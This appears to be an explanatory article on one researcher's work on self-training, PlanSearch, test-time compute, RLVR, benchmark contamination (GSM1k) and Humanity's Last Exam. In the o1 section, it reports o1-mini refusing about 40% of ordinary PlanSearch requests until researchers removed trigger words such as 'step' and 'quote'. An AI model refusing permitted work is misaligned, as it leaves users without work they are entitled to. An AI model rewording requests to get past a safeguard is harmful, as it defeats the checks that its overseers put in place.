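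Through self-training, the main model, with 582 million parameters, learned to add numbers of up to 28 digits before the 29-digit round failed. When answering directly, the final version was 98% to 100% accurate on sums of up to 29 digits, 88% accurate at 30 digits and 0% accurate at 35 or more. A smaller model that had been given correct examples of up to eight digits reached 24 digits. Earlier attempts at self-training had stalled after a few rounds.

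Addition is unusually well suited to this method. The problems have a natural order of difficulty, one short procedure solves them all, and swapping the numbers provides a way to check the answer. The researchers had taught the model that procedure at the start, so on its own it learned only to extend the procedure to longer numbers and to skip the written steps. Zhang and Parkes left open whether the approach would work for multiplication, let alone general mathematics or programming.

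### Searching over plans

At Scale AI, Zhang worked on test-time compute, the computation a trained model spends while answering. One simple way to use more of it is to have the model attempt each problem several times. Researchers measure the result by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

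When models get many attempts at each problem, it helps to have some chance of solving every problem. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 90%, 70% and 0.1% per attempt, and another with probabilities of 25%, 10% and 5%. The first has a higher pass@1, 53% compared with 13%. With 20 attempts, the first reaches only 67% and the second reaches 84%, because the first almost never solves the third problem.

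Wang and colleagues, with Zhang as last author, suspected that training chatbots to give a single good answer had made their attempts too similar. They found that models trained to follow instructions usually beat the "base" models they came from on the first attempt, but the base models often caught up or overtook them when both were given many attempts. Another experiment suggested that variety was most useful in the plans for a program. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 programs from the same plan, they tended to be nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so success depended mainly on finding the right plan.

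Their method, PlanSearch, has the model list several observations about a programming problem, typically three to six. Software forms every combination of up to two of them, which gives 11 combinations for four observations, counting the empty one. The model derives further observations from each combination, and the software combines these in the same way. For each resulting combination, the model writes a plan in ordinary language, criticizes it, proposes an alternative and turns both plans into code. This usually yields 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations may be false, but they still lead the model to different ideas.

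The team tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, using only recent problems that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | One ordinary attempt | 200 ordinary attempts | 200 PlanSearch attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 70.3 |
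| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

Comparing by number of attempts favors PlanSearch, because each of its attempts uses about 1,428 tokens (words or parts of words), while an ordinary attempt uses 244. With equal computation, PlanSearch did better only once the budget reached about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for seven of its attempts or 41 ordinary ones.

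Pass@k also overstates how useful either method would be to someone who can't check the answers. Claude's 77% is the share of problems for which at least one of 200 programs passed the hidden tests. A user without tests would have to choose a program, and a random choice is right no more often than a single attempt. PlanSearch made this worse for Claude by lowering its pass@1, because spreading attempts over many ideas leaves fewer for the best one. Programming contests partly solve this by publishing a few sample tests, which don't exist for essays or legal advice. When Wang and colleagues discarded programs that failed the sample tests, PlanSearch with Claude solved 77.1% of problems within 20 submissions.

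Zhang also co-wrote two papers on choosing among a model's attempts at a problem. In *Q-Probe*, Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) used a small scoring function, which took seconds to train, to pick from a model's sampled answers. This raised accuracy on a set of basic programming problems by 17% over the model alone. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) trained a scoring model to recognize unpromising solutions before they were finished. They could then discard up to 55% of the generated text without lowering the accuracy of a majority vote.

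### Reconstructing o1's curve

PlanSearch added almost nothing to o1-mini, which already used extra computation on its own. OpenAI introduced the o1 models in September 2024 with a chart of accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes accuracy as rising linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that such charts are easy to misread. The line is straight, but if ten times as much computation adds 10 points, the next 10 points require a hundred times the original amount.

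Zhang and Celia Chen reconstructed OpenAI's curve by using the public interface to o1-mini to compare accuracy with the number of tokens, and shared the result on Twitter. Such a test can show whether longer reasoning goes with better answers, but a token count is only a rough measure of computation, because a larger model uses more computation per token. OpenAI also hid the reasoning itself, so the curve can't show what the model did with its extra tokens or how OpenAI had trained it to use them. Wang and colleagues found that o1-mini refused about 40% of PlanSearch's requests, probably as a safeguard against exposing its reasoning, until they removed words such as "step" and "quote". Zhang and Chen's test also couldn't reproduce the other half of OpenAI's chart, which plotted accuracy against the computation used in training.

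### Self-training and test-time compute since 2024

The models in these experiments are now obsolete, and training has replaced PlanSearch's careful prompting. Wang and colleagues expected this change, writing that diversity should ultimately come from training rather than from search added afterward. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and other developers followed. The standard approach became reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), RLVR is appealing because a checker costs almost nothing to run and flattering answers can't sway it as they might a learned judge. But the method needs tasks with checkable answers, which rules out most open-ended requests.

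Zhang now summarizes the addition paper as training on reasoning that leads "to a correct answer". That description fits RLVR better than the paper, which used agreement among the model's own answers as a substitute for correctness. Later work found limits to this substitute. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for answers consistent with its other attempts. At first it nearly matched models trained on correct answers, but training then began to reinforce confident mistakes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that majority voting helped only models already specialized in mathematics. One general model improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output, which maximizes agreement.

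Better checks delay or prevent the collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to different versions of a question, much as Zhang and Parkes swapped the numbers in a sum, and in several settings it matched or beat training on correct answers. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) applied self-training to multiplication, keeping an answer only if at least four of five separately trained models agreed. This raised the accuracy of the training data for five-by-six-digit multiplication from 31% to 93.3%. Self-training thus extends beyond addition, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that consensus gives no independent guarantee that an answer is right.

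Extra test-time compute was also most clearly useful in mathematics. Its benefits elsewhere were less certain, so Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on eight demanding tasks in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*.

RLVR also brought back the trade-off between quality and variety. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had only a few attempts, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. Some researchers concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at what it could already do but adds no new abilities. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that when answers are numbers, a model with enough attempts can guess correctly by luck. It proposes counting only the problems that a model gets right in at least a set share of its attempts.

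Guessing may not explain the whole reversal. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. Training samples a limited number of attempts at each problem, so it often misses the rare correct ones and has nothing to reinforce. In an experiment with 3,000 problems, ordinary training lost some of these solutions, while a version that kept the model close to its original behavior on these problems preserved them.

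## Testing whether benchmark scores reflect memorized questions

A high benchmark score is weak evidence of a model's ability if the model saw the answers in training, so Wang and colleagues used only recent problems when they tested PlanSearch on LiveCodeBench. Zhang's first work on evaluation, HUSE, scored the quality and variety of a model's writing. At Scale AI, he studied whether models would score as well on questions none of them had seen as they did on a famous math test.

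Data contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It doesn't always change the score, since a model may learn nothing useful from seeing a question once. A model overfits to a benchmark if it scores higher there than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Contamination can cause overfitting, but so can training on thousands of similar problems. A model can still reason despite contamination or overfitting. For example, a model that solves 78% of the old questions and 68% of the new ones is overfit by 10 points, but it can still solve most problems it hasn't seen.

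### Building a matching test

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 grade school math problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, and its questions had been online for three years. Zhang and colleagues commissioned a private counterpart called GSM1k. They took the idea from a 2019 study in which Benjamin Recht and others rebuilt the test sets of two image recognition benchmarks.

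Scale's annotators each saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve, without using a language model. One new problem is to find how many weeks Marge must work, at $15 an hour and 30 hours a week, to buy a $3,600 car. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed an audit. The team then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because models do worse with big numbers. That left 1,205 problems, at a total cost of about $180,000.

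The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems were shown groups of five, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k. They identified the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and over 1,205 attempts the difference is small enough to be chance. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k. The new problems therefore seem no harder, although a test with 14 people could miss a modest difference.

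Zhang and colleagues also tested two models whose training data predated GSM8k and found almost no gap between their scores on the two sets. This check is weak, because neither model could solve more than about 6% of either set. Better evidence comes from Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, which did about two points better on the new questions. Still, *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) notes that the usefulness of a commissioned test set depends on how closely it matches the original. Zhang and colleagues warned that GSM1k and GSM8k were not identical.

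### How far scores fell

In the final version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models were overfit at almost every size. The most capable models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

The first version of the paper and early coverage in Tom's Guide's *AI models are getting better at grade school math* (2024) reported larger drops, of up to 13%. The 13% drop was for Math-Shepherd, a little-known math model built on one of Mistral's. Zhang gave a figure of 10% in his Twitter thread, which fits the results for the better-known Mistral and Phi models he singled out. The table shows some of the first version's results, in percent. The last column gives results for prompts whose worked examples did not come from GSM8k.

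| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 74.5 | 61.1 | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 85.9 | 76.0 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.2 | 68.4 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 76.9 | 67.7 | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 91.0 | 91.8 | −0.7 | 1.4 |

For the final version, Zhang and colleagues let models write up to 1,000 tokens instead of 256, because the old limit had cut some off mid-reasoning. Mixtral-8x22B, one of Mistral's models, now scored 76.7% on GSM8k and 74.8% on GSM1k, so its gap shrank from 9.2 points to 1.9. In the first version, changing the prompt had shrunk the gap by the same amount, and the team had guessed that examples from GSM8k triggered a model's memory of the benchmark. But the final version also used such examples, so the token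 limit seems the likelier cause of this model's early gap. It is unclear why the limit would have hurt the model only on the new questions.

A gap of 1.9 points could easily be luck. GSM8k's test set has 1,319 questions, according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), and GSM1k has 1,205. Mixtral-8x22B solved about 75.8% of them all. If it were equally good at both sets, the standard error of the gap, roughly the size that chance alone tends to produce, would be

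√(0.758 × 0.242 × (1/1,319 + 1/1,205)) ≈ 0.017.

Dividing the gap of 0.767 − 0.748 = 0.019 by the standard error gives a z-score of about 1.11. Zhang and colleagues report z = 1.138, a difference that rounding can explain, and p = 0.127. A model that was not overfit would show a gap at least this large about one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the test two-tailed, but a two-tailed test would count gaps in either direction and double p to about 0.25. A drop of 8 points is at least four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. They also put more weight on whole families of models than on single results, and the Phi and Mistral families showed gaps repeatedly.

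### Looking for memorized text

Models usually assign a higher probability to text they saw in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the probability each model assigned to the GSM8k test set, adjusted for length, with the model's score gap. Models that assigned the test set a higher probability tended to have larger gaps. The abstract reports a Spearman r² of 0.36. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, here of the models by probability and by gap, and its square is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. However, the body of the paper gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, which would make r² only 0.13. With either figure, the probability ranking accounts for less than half of the variation in the gap ranking.

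Several models do not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test set a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspected that its synthetic training data had exposed it to GSM8k's chains of reasoning but not the questions. The Llemma models assigned the test set a relatively high probability but had almost no gap, although their published training data contained a few GSM8k questions.

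A controlled experiment supports the idea that a little contamination may not affect a score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores stayed near those of clean models with up to ten copies, but jumped to the maximum with about 100. The gains vanished when the team reworded the questions or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized solutions without learning math they could apply to other problems. The models had at most 344 million parameters, so the results are only weak evidence of how a strong model would respond.

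Signs of memorized GSM8k text have also appeared in newer models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a contamination test to four small open models and flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8k samples across the models. The test flagged none after the researchers redefined the arithmetic operators without changing the wording or numbers. They concluded that only memorization could explain the difference. That seems too strong, because redefining the operators also changes the solutions, and a model might assign low probability to an unusual calculation whether or not it had memorized the original one.

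Zhang and colleagues suggested two further causes of overfitting that require no leaked questions. Developers may collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or they may release whichever checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) scores best on it. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 75%. On 1,319 questions, luck moves each score by about 1.2 points, so the best of the ten would score about 1.8 points too high on average if their errors were independent. Checkpoints of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which would reduce the effect. Picking the best-scoring checkpoint might explain a small gap, but not one of 8 points.

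### Can a strong model see the test and still reason?

Zhang and colleagues argued that overfit models could still reason. In the first version of their results, Phi-3-mini scored almost 10 points lower on the new questions than on the original benchmark, but it still solved 68% of them, about as many as a model with nearly 35 times as many parameters.

Contamination can also raise scores on other tests. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of French and English language models, some of which were deliberately trained on benchmark questions. Those models improved on some benchmarks left out of the training data, by up to 17 points on CareQA, a healthcare test. If training on GSM8k questions likewise raised a model's GSM1k score, the gap between the two scores would understate how much contamination had added to its GSM8k score.

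Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the frontier models' small gaps. The models' developers might have been more careful about data, or the models might have learned arithmetic well enough that having seen the test made little difference. They leaned toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and they doubted that the company had cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

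This inference looks weaker because memorization adds little to the score of a model that can already solve most of the problems. Suppose a model can work out a share s of problems and has memorized the answers to a share m of the old ones, regardless of difficulty. It then solves s of the new problems and s + m(1 − s) of the old ones, a gap of m(1 − s). With 20% memorized, a model that can work out half the problems has a gap of 10 points, while one that can work out 90% has a gap of only 2. GPT-4's negligible gap is therefore compatible with either clean data or a fair amount of memorization.

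Mistral Large was further from a perfect score, solving 85.3% of the new problems. Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct did about as well on GSM8k but dropped 9.9 points on the new problems, so by this calculation it had memorized about 41% of the answers. The same share would have given Mistral Large a gap of 6 points, but it had none. This suggests that Mistral Large had memorized less, since neither a high score nor strong reasoning explains the missing gap. Perhaps its training data happened to contain fewer copies of the test, which would require no special care by Mistral. Memorization might also be concentrated in easy problems that a strong model would solve anyway, in which case Zhang's explanation would still hold.

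In the final results, Mixtral-8x22B's gap was no longer distinguishable from zero, so Mistral Large was not clearly the family's only exception. Size alone does not prevent contamination from raising scores either. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from the same number of leaked copies of test questions, at least within the small range they tested. Mistral Large is therefore poor evidence that strong models generalize, though the idea is plausible and may fully explain the results of models scoring over 90%.

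### The leaderboard and the promised release

Scale also used GSM1k for a public ranking, Scale AI's *Math*, and listed Zhang and Vaughn Robinson first among the team. People picked out each model's final answer by hand for the ranking, whereas the software used for the paper had marked correct answers wrong if their format was unexpected. Claude 3 Opus scored 82.5% in the first version of the paper and 95.2% in the ranking. That 12.7-point difference is at least as large as nearly every gap between GSM8k and GSM1k scores. The top model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 96.6%, which left little room to tell better models apart. A later copy of Scale AI's *Math* marks the ranking as deprecated from January 2025.

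Zhang and colleagues first promised to publish GSM1k by the end of 2025, then moved the deadline to June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Scale AI seems to have published it, though perhaps late. A copy of Scale's *gsm1k* page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, saved in February 2026, offered the test set, and one of the page's files dates from about March 2025. It is unknown when the page became public, and no announcement has surfaced. The leaderboard page, last updated in July 2025, still described only 50 questions as public, but that text may have been out of date.

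Other researchers were using GSM1k by January 2026, when *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reported that the SDAR-Chat family of models scored 2 to 7 points lower on it than on GSM8k. Zhang and colleagues had promised to release GSM1k under the permissive MIT license, but its license field on Hugging Face is empty, and in August 2026 Braun described the set as "not redistributable at all". Now that the questions are online, developers of new models also have to guard against training on GSM1k itself.

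### Humanity's Last Exam

As grade school arithmetic became too easy for AI models, Scale and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built a much harder test. Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which Nature published in 2026. Leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, so the team wanted questions at the limit of what experts know. Zhang is sixth in a list of more than 1,000 authors, most of whom contributed questions.

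Contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Their questions needed a single answer that was easy to check but hard to find online. Several leading models tried each question, and only the questions they failed went on to expert reviewers. The final public set has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other fields. The organizers kept further questions private to test for overfitting, much as Zhang's team had done with GSM1k.

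This filter guaranteed low scores at first, but it also raised the share of questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter then passes 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 flawed ones, so the share of flawed questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Expert reviewers have to catch the flawed questions that pass the filter.

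In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. Experts who rechecked the answers for the exam's makers disagreed with about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% across the public set. The makers said this rate was similar to those of other well-known benchmarks and announced a version that they would keep revising.

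In Phan and colleagues' paper, OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the full set of questions, at 8%, and o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. Later models have done far better, but they have less room left to improve than it seems. If 15% of the official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.
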